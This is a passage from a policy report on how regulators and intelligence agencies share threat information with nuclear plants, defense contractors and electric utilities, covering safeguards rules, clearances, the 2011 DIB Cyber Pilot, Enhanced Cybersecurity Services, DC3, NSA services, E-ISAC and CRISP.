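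Opponents of a plant can ask for access too. If a group in an NRC hearing requests a protected document, its originator decides whether the group needs it, unless NRC staff also hold a copy, in which case they decide. The hearing's presiding officer settles any dispute, so the decision on need does not rest entirely with the originator. An expert for the group would still have to pass the checks. Outsiders who want to question a classified threat assessment have no comparably simple procedure.

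### Keeping it and sending it

Readers of SGI can keep it at the plant and work from it at their desks. When nobody authorized is with the document, it must be in a locked security container with nothing on it to indicate the contents. It can be left unlocked in an alarm station or any other room that authorized people occupy continuously. Staff can copy what they need without asking the originator. They can send a document by first-class mail or by a delivery company that tracks its packages, but it must be in two sealed envelopes, with the outer one unmarked.

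SGI is harder to handle on computers. Staff must currently write and store it on a stand-alone computer not connected to any network open to unauthorized users. Unless the computer is in a locked container, it must start from a removable drive that staff put in a locked container after use. This would be slow for an engineering team spread over several cities.

The first page of every SGI document shows the name of the person who decided it was SGI and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions. Anyone can face civil penalties, whether or not they work for a licensee. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a willful violation can bring up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the offender meant to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage.

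In its June 2026 proposal, NRC conceded that it had historically expected people to treat SGI "more like classified information" and called the current rules very restrictive. The proposal would let staff view SGI on networked computers if the documents stayed on a protected central system and the user's machine only displayed them. Staff could also discuss SGI over commercial encrypted phone services that meet a federal standard, without NRC's prior approval of the equipment. NRC was thinking particularly of companies designing new reactors, whose engineers need the threat details while the plans are still changing. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker based on NRC's schedule, gave January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

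NRC's weakest argument is that strict handling does not fit a DBT that focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors." The people who might attack a plant are not necessarily the people who might steal its security plans. A foreign intelligence service could break into a network, copy the plans and keep them for a war, or pass them to someone else. The proposed controls may well be good enough to prevent that, but whether they are depends on who might break into the computers, which the DBT does not specify. NRC's argument would not apply to a company whose main worry is foreign spies.

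### The few who hold clearances

Some plant employees can also read classified material. Their employer applies to NRC, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) normally investigates them, and NRC decides whether giving them access would create a security risk (NRC, 2022). The employer has no say in that decision.

NRC grants two kinds of clearance. The lower, L, generally allows access to Secret intelligence. The higher, Q, also covers Top Secret intelligence and the more sensitive Restricted Data, a separate legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of their materials. NRC's *Appendix A to Part 25* pairs L with a "Tier 3" investigation and Q with the more thorough "Tier 5."

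No job at a plant automatically comes with a security clearance. According to NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 25 Access Authorization*, the clearance rules cover only people who may need classified information in connection with a license, an application or another activity the Commission approves. The obvious candidates are the security manager and an executive who can authorize spending. If the company holds a facility clearance, which allows it to handle classified matter, its senior manager and facility security officer must be cleared.

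The company does not always need its own secure room. The NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement* distinguishes licensees that hold classified matter on site from those whose staff only need to see it at a government building or someone else's cleared site. Uranium enrichment companies are usually in the first group because their technology is itself secret. A power plant can use the second arrangement, but its staff must travel whenever there is something to read. Before the visit, the employer sends a letter confirming, among other things, that the employee needs to know the information.

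NRC's paperwork estimates give only a rough idea of how narrow this route is, because they count organizations that would have to change their paperwork, not cleared people. In the 2026 proposal, NRC expected 20 respondents a year under the rules for companies with classified matter and 56 under the rules on physical protection.

The employer pays for each clearance. NRC charges the plant whatever DCSA bills for the investigation, plus a processing fee of 90.2% of that bill. If DCSA charged, for example, $400 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,000 for a Tier 5, the totals would be $761 and $9,510. Those sums are trivial for a nuclear plant, and the wait is probably a bigger problem. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding 90% of clearance applications across the government within an average of 60 days, and agencies have often missed it by months. A plant can pay for priority handling of a Q application,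 but it still has to know well in advance whom it will want to send to a briefing.

### What a cleared manager can pass on

Suppose a cleared security manager learns at a Secret briefing that a terrorist group has been practicing with a particular cutting tool. The manager cannot name the tool, the group or the briefing to an uncleared engineer who is designing a fence for the plant. The manager can order a stronger fence and cite any SGI guidance that supports one. But the engineer would have to choose the steel without knowing what it needs to resist, and might spend the money on making the fence taller rather than harder to cut.

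A manager's order based on a classified report can also reveal some of its contents. If a plant suddenly replaces one kind of lock on every gate, its locksmith will have a fair idea of what the manager learned. It is therefore often safer for the manager to ask NRC for a version that colleagues may read. NRC would then have to ask the agency that wrote the report, because it cannot declassify another agency's intelligence on its own.

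Under the 2026 proposal, a company would have to report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information to the NRC's operations center within an hour of discovering it, and follow up in writing within 48 hours. A manager who knows this will tend to say too little for fear of making a mistake.

The clearance is most useful for decisions the manager can make alone. A manager who has seen the evidence can judge whether a vague public warning justifies paying the guards overtime. The manager can also tell a doubtful chief executive that the money is worth spending, though the chief executive may have to take that on trust.

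### NRC's threat advisories

DBT documents stay in force for years, so NRC needs a faster way to tell plants about a new danger. Its Information Assessment Team of headquarters and regional staff is on call at all hours to assess reported threats to the facilities NRC licenses. The branch that deals with the intelligence agencies leads the team. When the team thinks plants should know about something, it initiates a threat advisory, which NRC sends to "selected" licensees. NRC does not publish how it selects them. An advisory about a threat to boats on one river would presumably go to the plants beside that river, and an advisory about a new way of defeating fences would go to all licensees.

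Security managers learn from an advisory what to look out for, and often respond with temporary measures such as extra patrols, more vehicle searches or fewer visitors. On September 11, 2001, NRC advised all power plants to go to their highest level of security, and it sent further advisories in the following months. In August 2002 it adopted a scale of threat levels matching the national color-coded alerts of the time. Each level came with protective measures, so managers no longer had to devise a response under pressure.

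If a threat persists, NRC has to issue an order or change its rules, because an advisory does not permanently change what a plant must do. In February 2002, NRC concluded that the danger would not pass quickly and ordered plants to adopt interim security measures. Guards had responded to the advisories within hours, but the legal requirement took more than five months. Without the advisories, plants would have had much less reason to act in the meantime.

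Even an advisory would come too late for a threat from the air, so the NRC has arranged to get early warning from the Federal Aviation Administration and from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Security*. The plant learns only that a threat is approaching, and it needs no other information at that point.

The Information Assessment Team also depends on reports from plants. A plant must notify NRC within 15 minutes of an actual or expected attack, and must also report suspicious activity. A stranger photographing one plant's gate may mean nothing, but the team can compare reports and notice that the same car was at three plants. NRC disclosed in the 2026 proposal that no licensee had ever used its special procedure for reporting cyberattacks. Plants had used the general safety and security channels instead, so NRC proposed to drop the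 special procedure.

### What other nuclear operators receive

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, recommends much the same division of knowledge. Under its 2021 guide on national threat assessments, the state's intelligence, police and regulatory bodies assess the threat together, using whatever secret sources they have. A competent authority, usually the regulator, then turns the assessment into a DBT, or into a simpler "representative threat statement" for less dangerous facilities. Operators who need either document receive it and must protect it, but they do not need to receive the assessment behind it.

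The guide also includes operators in discussions of the DBT before it becomes final, since they know what a new requirement would involve. Someone at the company must therefore be allowed to read the draft. The IAEA's guidance is not binding, and it lets each state decide how secret the DBT should be and what checks its readers must pass. The NRC considered the IAEA's 2011 recommendations and its 2018 guide on physical protection when drafting its own guidance for newer reactors.

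The US Department of Energy uses a stricter version at its nuclear weapons sites. Private contractors run these sites under government supervision, and the department gives them a classified DBT. Their planners and guards already hold clearances because they work around weapons, parts and designs that are secret, so letting the planners read a classified threat document requires little extra vetting. A commercial power plant would have to clear its planners, and perhaps its outside engineers, just so they could read the document.

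The department has an equivalent of SGI. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act lets it restrict unclassified details of security measures in its defense programs, under a harm test similar to the NRC's. The department uses this power for some security information but keeps the main threat document classified.

Clearances did not make the department much faster or prevent disputes over the threat. GAO reported in 2004 that the department had taken almost two years after September 11 to issue a new DBT, which came out in May 2003, a month after NRC's. The intelligence agencies had been late with the classified assessment on which the DBT was based, the department's own review was long, and officials disagreed sharply about how large and capable a terrorist force might be and how much defending against it would cost.

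Good information about attackers also did not improve basic maintenance. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They were far weaker than any attacker in the DBT, but cameras were out of order and guards had become used to false alarms.

Britain is similarly strict with civilian plants. The government writes the planning assumptions, long known as the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, and operators base their security plans on them. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, approves the plans and makes vetting decisions for the industry's staff. Vetting ranges from a basic check of identity and criminal record to Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the person's private life and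 finances. Staff who regularly work with Secret documents need the Security Check, which falls between the two.

A British planner must therefore pass national security vetting to see details that an American counterpart could read after an FBI check and the employer's approval. Vetting gives the British government more control over who reads the assumptions, but a site that hires a new engineering firm may have to wait for the firm's staff to be cleared. British penalties are at least as serious as those for an ordinary SGI violation. A 2001 law allows up to seven years in prison for disclosures that might prejudice nuclear security, if the person intended that result or was reckless about it.

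Britain also differs in using armed police to guard its most sensitive nuclear sites. The officers belong to the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialized force that the operators largely pay for. The government can therefore write its threat assumptions without considering legal limits on the weapons private guards may carry, which have constrained the NRC's DBT for decades.

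## Defense contractors and the classified attack signatures of 2011

A computer can apply some kinds of intelligence without anyone at the protected company reading them. In May 2011 the US Defense Department began testing this idea with some of its largest contractors, whose networks hold weapons designs that foreign states would like to steal. It called the trial the Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cyber Pilot, after the government's term for the companies that supply the military.

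### How the pilot worked

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects traces of foreign hackers' tools when it intercepts foreign communications. It supplied some of these traces to the pilot as classified signatures. A signature can be based on a program's name, size or file fingerprint, or on the path by which the program reached its target, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Improving Security*.

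The NSA gave the signatures to the internet providers that carried the contractors' traffic. EPIC, a privacy group that later sued for records of the pilot, names AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink as the providers and lists 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, CSC and SAIC. Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) puts the number of contractors at 17, and HeraldNet's *Department of Internet Defense* mentions about 20 contractors and four providers.

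The provider's equipment compared a contractor's incoming mail with the signatures and could stop a matching message, such as a foreign intelligence service's email with a malicious attachment, before it reached the company's servers. A contractor protected this way never saw the signatures. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, also spoke of participants loading signatures themselves, according to Dark Reading's *DOD expanding contractor cybersecurity program*, so a few companies with cleared staff may have seen some.

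Some Justice Department officials worried that the pilot would break laws that require a court order or one party's consent for government surveillance of private internet traffic. The contractors had volunteered, and NSA said that it would neither filter the traffic itself nor receive any malicious code the providers caught. EPIC still objected, arguing that documents from its lawsuit showed the Defense Department advising companies on how to get around the wiretap law. Not receiving the captured code probably made it harder for NSA to tell which signatures worked and how attackers were adapting.

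### What the design protects and what it withholds

The main advantage of the design is that a provider can protect more companies without showing them the signatures. At the leak rate assumed earlier, telling three providers instead of 20 contractors cuts the chance of at least one leak from 9.5% to 1.5%. The real risk is higher than 1.5%, because a provider has many employees and is itself an attractive target, but it doesn't grow with each new customer.

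However, the source is not completely safe, because every successful block gives the attacker some reason to suspect that somebody has a signature. Keeping the signature secret does slow the attacker in working out what the filter recognizes.

The contractor learns much less from a block. If the provider stops an email addressed to three engineers who work on the same radar, the company's security chief may learn that the provider blocked something, but not which state sent it, what else that state can do, or whether it has a way into the network other than email. That makes it hard to decide whether to move the radar drawings to a separate network, or whether to warn the antenna supplier.

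The security chief also cannot search last year's mail for the same attachment. An earlier copy may have arrived before NSA wrote the signature, and the filter does nothing about a program already inside the network. If the filter stops a legitimate email, the company cannot judge whether the signature is too broad.

The pilot protected contractors against particular attacks but gave them little knowledge they could use elsewhere, so a contractor that left the program would have kept little benefit from it. A nuclear plant's planners, by contrast, can at least use the design basis threat (DBT) to work out defenses the regulator never thought of.

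### The Carnegie Mellon evaluation

Officials were enthusiastic at first. They called NSA's signatures their "special sauce," and after 90 days they said the providers had blocked hundreds of attempted intrusions.

The Defense Department commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to evaluate the pilot. The department sent the study to Congress in January 2012 but did not release it publicly, so outsiders know about it mainly from a Washington Post report, which the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* excerpts. The pilot succeeded as a test of whether secret signatures could be shared through the providers, since the study found that they could be trusted with NSA's data and that the government could avoid monitoring private networks directly.

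The signatures themselves did less well. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) reports that the trial detected 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA's data. This apparently means data that the companies did not already have, so they would have detected the other 50 incidents without NSA's help.

One reason was that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages, according to the study, a predictable risk when short-lived indicators have to pass through classified channels. The contractors also had good information of their own. They were among the most frequently attacked companies in the world, they employed large security teams, and the Defense Department had been running a separate threat-sharing program for contractors since 2008.

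Two out of 52 is about 4%, but the sample is too small to estimate the true share precisely. Even if the 52 incidents were a random sample of independent attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 13%. They were probably neither random nor independent, since one hacking group often attacks several contractors with the same tools.

The count also leaves out any attack that nobody detected. If NSA's signatures missed many of these, the pilot was even less effective than it looks. The count also treats all incidents as equal, although one of the two that NSA's data caught might have been the theft of an aircraft design and most of the other 50 might have been minor. The claim of hundreds of blocked intrusions doesn't necessarily contradict the study, because a single incident can involve hundreds of emails, but the pilot's apparent success depends on which of these is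 counted.

The press accounts do not give the number of signatures NSA supplied, which makes the two detections hard to judge. If NSA supplied thousands, its knowledge added little to what the contractors had. If it supplied only a few dozen, two detections might be a respectable result, and the obvious remedy would be to supply more. The successor program's feed of 50 to 60 indicators three times a week suggests that the number in the pilot was small.

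Carnegie Mellon's researchers thought the measures could particularly benefit companies with less mature defenses, but the pilot recruited the biggest weapons makers, which needed them least. The two detections are therefore weak evidence about what a small supplier with one IT manager would have gained.

Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters the pilot had largely been successful and the study offered lessons for improving it. He considered the pilot one more tool for managing risk, not a "perfect" or "bulletproof" one. He also said most partnerships between government and business added little to cybersecurity, and this one was among the first to provide some measurable protection. Two detections seem weak evidence for that last claim, although he may have had classified results in mind.

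Representative James Langevin, who co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus, argued that signature-based defenses alone would never be enough to secure contractors or critical infrastructure. His objection would hold even if NSA had delivered its signatures instantly, because signatures can detect only attacks that somebody has already seen.

### Extending the pilot to other industries

The government had decided to continue the program before the study reached Congress. In November 2011 it extended the pilot by at least 120 days, and in January 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over working with the internet providers, while the Defense Department continued to work with the contractors. In February 2013 President Obama ordered DHS to extend the program to all 16 industries the government classes as critical infrastructure, including banking, energy, health care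 and water. The program became known as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services.

The flow of information stayed much the same. Intelligence agencies and other parts of the government gave indicators to a DHS team, which reviewed them for relevance and private data and passed them to approved providers over classified connections. The providers used them to protect paying customers. A company could also receive the indicators directly to protect only its own network, but it had to meet the same security requirements as a provider. The government charged nothing for the indicators.

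A year later, few companies had joined. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014), based on an audit between November 2013 and March 2014, found customers in only three of the 16 industries: defense, energy and communications. By May 2014, 40 companies were participating. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the required security. Only two providers were operating, and DHS had added none since taking over the program.

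DHS could take eight months to vet a provider. It had to check the provider's buildings, clear its staff and examine its network, because the indicators could be classified as high as Top Secret with additional restrictions. Providers had little reason to go through this for a handful of customers, and the shortage of providers in most industries in turn held down demand. DHS left most of the marketing to the providers. Sternstein (2014) asked the chemical industry's trade association about the program for *Who Receives Hacker Threat Info From DHS?*, and its spokesman had not heard of it.

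A financial industry leader told Sternstein that many banks stayed out because they already got warnings from their own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) and the Treasury, and did not want to pay an internet provider for similar material. For many, getting clearances and building secure rooms to receive the indicators directly was not an option.

They may not have missed much. One provider told the inspector general that some indicators were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. This was one company's opinion, but DHS could not refute it, because its analysts reviewed the indicators by hand and could not check whether they were accurate or unique to the program.

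If the provider was right, companies were paying for security measures that most of the feed did not need. Even one Top Secret indicator in a batch of 60 requires the recipient to have cleared staff and protected equipment. The agencies could have sent the unclassified indicators separately, to far more companies and probably faster.

DHS accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, which were to put more resources into vetting, promote the program better and build a system for managing the indicators. It had already installed the system in May 2014, and the inspector general closed that recommendation. But DHS defended keeping some human review to protect privacy and avoid blocking lawful communications. Its spokesman said DHS intended the program to supplement companies' existing security, not replace it.

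By 2021 the program had opened to any US-based organization, which could buy the service from one of three providers, according to the *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that had taken over the program. Customers could have the provider block malicious emails or connections to malicious domains, or have it look for suspicious patterns in their traffic and send alerts, which at least gave them something to investigate.

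It is unclear whether anyone still receives the service. CISA has archived its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* as outdated. That page describes an early stage of the program, so its archiving does not prove that the program has ended. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) promotes a newer set of commercial and open-source security services to operators in energy, water, communications, health care and transportation, and does not mention ECS.

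### What contractors receive now

Defense contractors can now get help from two places. The older is the Defense Department's own sharing program, founded in 2008 and run by its Cyber Crime Center (DC3). *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners* (Collins, 2026) reported that the program had more than 1,200 member companies when it reopened to new ones in April 2026. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) gave the figure as 1,300 the following month. The defense industrial base has more than 100,000 companies, so the program reaches little more than 1% of them, though these presumably include many of the largest.

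Any company in the Pentagon's supply chain that handles sensitive unclassified information can join. It pays a few hundred dollars for a certificate that lets it exchange encrypted email with DC3, and agrees to use what it receives only for defense and not to pass it on. In return it gets threat reports, malware analysis and profiles of particular attackers. The profiles may come closest to the capability assessments that the 2011 pilot withheld. A member can also report what it finds on its own networks, and DC3 passes the findings to the other members without naming the company.

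DC3 issued 1,296 threat reporting products and 170,503 indicators in 2025, according to its annual report (DC3, 2025). It issued roughly 3,300 indicators a week, about 20 times as many as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services supplied in 2014. DC3 also began developing a platform to send indicators automatically, which should help with the staleness that Carnegie Mellon found.

The program's director, Terry Kalka, told Host that 95% of its threat data was unique compared with commercial sources. If so, that is a big improvement on the feed the DHS inspector general heard about. But an indicator can be unique because nobody else has found it or because nobody else thinks it worth keeping. A better measure would be Carnegie Mellon's count of intrusions that members detected only because of the program's data.

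NSA offers its own help through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The center had one industry partner in its first year and more than 1,300 four years later, according to the agency's fiscal 2024 review (NSA, 2024). By then, 1,000 companies had enrolled in its free services, which are mainly for small businesses. A company qualifies if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information, although a 2026 memorandum offers AI companies similar support. Enrollment can take less than half an hour.

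NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four services, and a company can choose any of them:

- Protective DNS checks each internet domain that a company's computers try to reach, and blocks the ones that NSA or others know to be malicious.
- Attack surface management looks for weaknesses in the company's internet-facing systems and ranks them by urgency.
- Autonomous penetration testing uses AI to attack the company's internal network and show what an intruder could reach.
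- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company's analysts a secure channel to NSA's.

Protective DNS is the closest descendant of the 2011 pilot. A commercial provider runs the filter, and NSA adds indicators from its signals intelligence. NSA's program blocked 3.4 million threats for a group of just over 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe. Indicators from NSA were directly responsible for 3.2 million of those blocks, or 94%, compared with 4% of the incidents in the pilot.

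But the two percentages measure different things. The NSA figure works out to about 170,000 blocked threats per supplier, so it very likely includes repeated attempts by the same infected machines or automated scripts to reach the same domains. NSA also does not say how many of those domains an ordinary commercial filter would have blocked. The services probably help small companies a good deal, as Carnegie Mellon's researchers expected, but the 94% is poor evidence of how much of that help depends on classified intelligence.

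The testing services depend less on classified intelligence. In a small trial of autonomous penetration testing, companies found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities in their internal networks. The companies could fix these vulnerabilities without knowing which state might have used them.

The collaboration channel does the most to fill the gap that the 2011 design left. A contractor's analysts receive non-public intelligence about threats to their industry and can ask NSA's analysts about it. NSA had more than 800 such channels in fiscal 2024 and counted around 35,000 analytical exchanges. The exchanges also help NSA. It knows a lot about foreign states' plans and capabilities, but its chief of DIB defense told ClearanceJobs that it "rightly" cannot see how those states are attacking companies' networks at home. In one case, several companies told NSA that hackers were scanning contractors for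 a known weakness, and NSA warned other contractors before it could detect any break-ins. Companies do not have to report incidents to the center, although their contracts may require them to report to the Defense Department.

DC3's nearest equivalent is a meeting between its analysts and a single company's. DC3 held 26 such meetings and outreach sessions in 2025, so the great majority of its members cannot have had one.

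## Electric utilities, their information-sharing center and the CRISP sensors

Electric utilities learn about many attacks from one another. They report what they see to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects threat information for one industry and shares it with members and government. Little of this information is classified. Many utilities also take part in the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), in which a government laboratory compares their network traffic with classified intelligence and warns them about anything suspicious.

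### How industries came to have sharing centers

President Clinton called for such a center in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which he signed in May 1998. He wanted companies to create a single private one, possibly modeled in part on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks disease outbreaks. Industries built their own centers instead. Banks and electric utilities each had one by the end of 1999, and more than two dozen now exist, serving industries such as health care, water, aviation and car manufacturing.

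Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) get their funding in different ways. Banks pay their center dues that rise with the size of the bank. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes and enforces standards for the grid, runs the electricity center, E-ISAC. NERC raises most of its budget from utilities, which pass the cost on to their customers. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, depended heavily on federal money until 2025.

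E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) encourages members to report anything suspicious early, even without all the details. A member might send in a phishing email, the address of a computer that keeps probing its remote login page, or a note about a drone over a substation. Staff compare the report with others, remove whatever would identify the member unless it agrees to be named, and send the result to the other members. A color label shows who may see it, from red (only the people it was sent to) to clear (anyone). A member that ignores the label may lose the others' trust but, unlike someone who leaks classified intelligence, doesn't risk prison.

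These reports have different strengths from an intelligence agency's. They describe what happened on utility networks, and they can reach thousands of people without clearances within hours. But utilities can report only what they detect, so their reports will rarely reveal a tool that a foreign service has built but not yet used, or why that service is interested in substations.

### What the electricity center provides

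In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), E-ISAC's chief executive told a House subcommittee that the center has more than 1,900 member and partner organizations. Its members account for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America. The center keeps watch around the clock, posts reports on a secure website and holds conference calls, often within hours of a major incident. It also offers an automated feed of indicators that members can load directly into their security software.

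American Electric Power, a large utility based in Ohio, automatically adds E-ISAC's indicators to its scanning and blocking systems. Its security chief, Steve Swick, said that the company did not consider E-ISAC a viable source of information when he started, but that the center had since become "very critical." Swick was not neutral, since he sat on E-ISAC's executive committee, but the company's use of the indicators to block traffic is better evidence of trust than his praise.

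E-ISAC also teaches utilities to write their own descriptions of the attacker they should plan for, as NRC does for nuclear plants. It has held more than 25 workshops on the method since 2017. Participants work through attack scenarios, decide which consequences would be unacceptable and choose upgrades to prevent them. NERC's mandatory standards mostly list controls, such as restricting access to control centers and installing software fixes, and do not specify an attacker. Each utility must therefore largely decide for itself how strong an attacker to plan for, using whatever intelligence it can get.

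### Whether NERC's role discourages reporting

NERC can seek fines of millions of dollars from utilities that violate its cybersecurity standards. A utility that reports a break-in may also be admitting that it failed to install a required fix, so it has some reason to keep quiet.

NERC keeps E-ISAC organizationally separate from its enforcement staff to try to remove utilities' reason for withholding information. Under a code of conduct, E-ISAC does not carry out compliance reviews or disclose a member's identity without consent, and members can post anonymously. Utilities must still file the incident reports that NERC's standards require, so the regulator will learn of any incident that is serious enough.

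The best evidence that utilities withhold information dates from 2019. Vasquez (2021), in *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise*, reported that only 10% of E-ISAC's members shared anything through its secure website that year, and that a couple of organizations accounted for a large part of the submissions. Manny Cancel, E-ISAC's chief at the time, said that utilities under attack were too busy to share and that some still feared NERC's auditors. Patrick Miller, a former NERC auditor, wanted to move the center out of NERC. Swick thought the separation was clear but said a few utilities still had concerns.

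The 10% figure does not show how often fear of auditors kept utilities from reporting. It covers only the website, and members can also report by email or telephone. Many small utilities may have had nothing to report, or nobody able to spot an attack. The government's automated indicator feed also gets most of its material from very few contributors, although it has no connection to NERC. That suggests lack of time and staff matters at least as much as fear.

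The argument continued after 2021. Energy Central's *NERC's role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information* highlighted a report that raised the same concern, published by CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity. One reader agreed and complained that electricity customers were paying $38 million for E-ISAC when utilities could use MS-ISAC instead. The piece also quoted the view that worries about the relationship were "overblown."

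NERC's authority is also useful because it lets NERC require utilities to report their progress on some alerts. NERC sent one of these alerts after hackers planted malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software in 2020, and about a quarter of the utilities that responded had installed the update. A purely voluntary center would probably have had more trouble getting an industry-wide figure. NERC's fees also give E-ISAC a steadier income than a federal grant would.

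### How CRISP works

The Department of Energy developed CRISP with electric utilities and transferred its management to E-ISAC in 2014. A participating utility installs a sensor, known as an information sharing device, at the boundary of its business network. The sensor records data about traffic going in and out, encrypts it and sends it to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the department's research centers. Analysts there look for signs of attack using unclassified and classified tools. They send the utility an alert or report it can act on, and brief its staff if necessary.

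Suppose a utility's billing server contacts a rented computer in Ohio at two o'clock every morning. Its staff assume the connection is a backup. An analyst at the laboratory knows from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service rents the computer. The analyst can ask the utility to examine the billing server without mentioning the messages. If three other utilities are contacting the same computer, the analyst can also infer that the intelligence service is probably interested in the whole industry, which none of the four utilities could have worked out alone.

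CRISP sends utilities' network traffic to analysts who already have access to the classified intelligence. This avoids several of the weaknesses of the 2011 contractor pilot, in which NSA sent secret signatures to internet providers. The laboratory can use new intelligence as soon as its analysts receive it, without waiting for someone to turn it into a signature and deliver it. E-ISAC's analysts also search the collected data for threats that earlier checks missed, and utilities have someone to ask about an alert.

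In exchange, the utility must let a government-linked program monitor its network traffic. Miller told Vasquez that utilities had not always been comfortable with where the data would go or who would see it. E-ISAC states that participants keep ownership of their data.

It is less clear how much classified information utilities receive in return. Ball testified that participants received both unclassified and classified threat information. But according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven agencies' inspectors general, the Department of Energy shared no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024. Both statements could be true if the classified information reached utilities in briefings or from other agencies. Most of the benefit probably does not depend on sharing classified information, because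 the laboratory can use it to pick out suspicious traffic and then send back an unclassified answer.

### What CRISP has detected

Ball's main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into infrastructure to be able to disrupt it later. He testified that CRISP began reporting on the group to participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and US agencies named it publicly. The warning was much earlier than those in the contractor pilot, where the signatures were stale, and it reached utilities while many of them could still look for intruders on their own networks.

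But one success does not show how often CRISP works. Ball did not say how many intrusions it had found, how many utilities were affected or what proportion of its alerts were false alarms. He was also asking Congress to fund part of the program.

CRISP can also provide reassurance. After the SolarWinds hack, E-ISAC used CRISP data to tell the government that there was little sign of the hackers' activity in the electricity industry. The government needed to know that quickly because at least nine federal agencies were among the victims.

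This reassurance is limited because the sensors watch the boundary of a utility's business network. They can miss an intruder who moves between machines inside it or reaches the separate equipment that controls generators and substations. This makes Volt Typhoon difficult to spot, because it gets in through hacked home and office routers and then relies heavily on legitimate programs already on the victim's computers.

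The Department of Energy (2020) announced a pilot to connect CRISP to Essence, a sensor that can detect unusual behavior in control equipment. By August 2021, a national association of electric cooperatives had deployed Essence at 57 of its members. But E-ISAC's 2026 guide still describes CRISP as reporting on activity in IT networks, which suggests that coverage of control networks has not become a standard part of CRISP.

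### What small utilities miss

CRISP participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers, but a few big companies serve many of those customers, and the country has roughly 3,000 utilities. Of about 160 million customer accounts nationwide, up to 16 million could belong to homes and businesses whose utilities don't participate.

Price has been the main obstacle. Vasquez reported that CRISP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars around the time of the SolarWinds hack, though the cost of installing the sensors had since fallen. An earlier E&E News report, *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, described the department's plans for a cheaper, simpler version unofficially called CRISP Light.

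Since 2018 the department has helped smaller utilities, most of them cooperatives or town-owned, join through a program called CRISP +30. Ball put the program's past funding at about $3 million a year, which would cover 30 utilities at $100,000 each but come to only $1,000 each if spread across the whole industry. Size is also a poor guide to how attractive a utility is to a foreign state. Ball pointed out that some small utilities serve important defense sites in remote areas.

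A utility outside CRISP can read the indicators the program produces, because E-ISAC posts them for other members. But no one at the laboratory compares the utility's traffic with classified intelligence. The utility has to search its own records, which it may not have kept, and it can't ask a CRISP analyst whether a match is serious. It also gets no warning about an attack that only its traffic would reveal. If hackers practice on small utilities outside CRISP first, larger utilities also miss that early evidence of an attack.

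Small utilities also need help understanding the information they receive. A survey by the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by towns and other public bodies, found that E-ISAC should sort and assess threats and explain them in a way its members could use. More indicators may do little good at a small utility where the person responsible for security also maintains the billing system.

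For longer-term questions, the department has been setting up an Energy Threat Analysis Center, where energy company staff meet government analysts in classified and unclassified sessions. They have discussed the war in Ukraine, supply chains and weaknesses in control equipment. These meetings suit capability assessments better than CRISP's alerts do, and they let engineers explain to intelligence agencies which equipment matters. But few companies can take part, and in December 2025 Ball was still asking Congress to authorize the center.

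### The government's automated feed

CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, offers a much broader service called Automated Indicator Sharing. Since 2016, the service has passed only unclassified indicators between computers at government agencies, companies and ISACs. It is free, and participants can send indicators as well as receive them.

CISA now relies on unclassified indicators by choice. In December 2023 it shut down Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the civilian successor to the contractor pilot, and it shared no classified indicators in 2024. According to IC OIG, CISA had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than any assumed successes justified. The program had run for more than a decade, and the banks that declined to join it held much the same view.

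The unclassified feed has also attracted few users. The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) includes the following figures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
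| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
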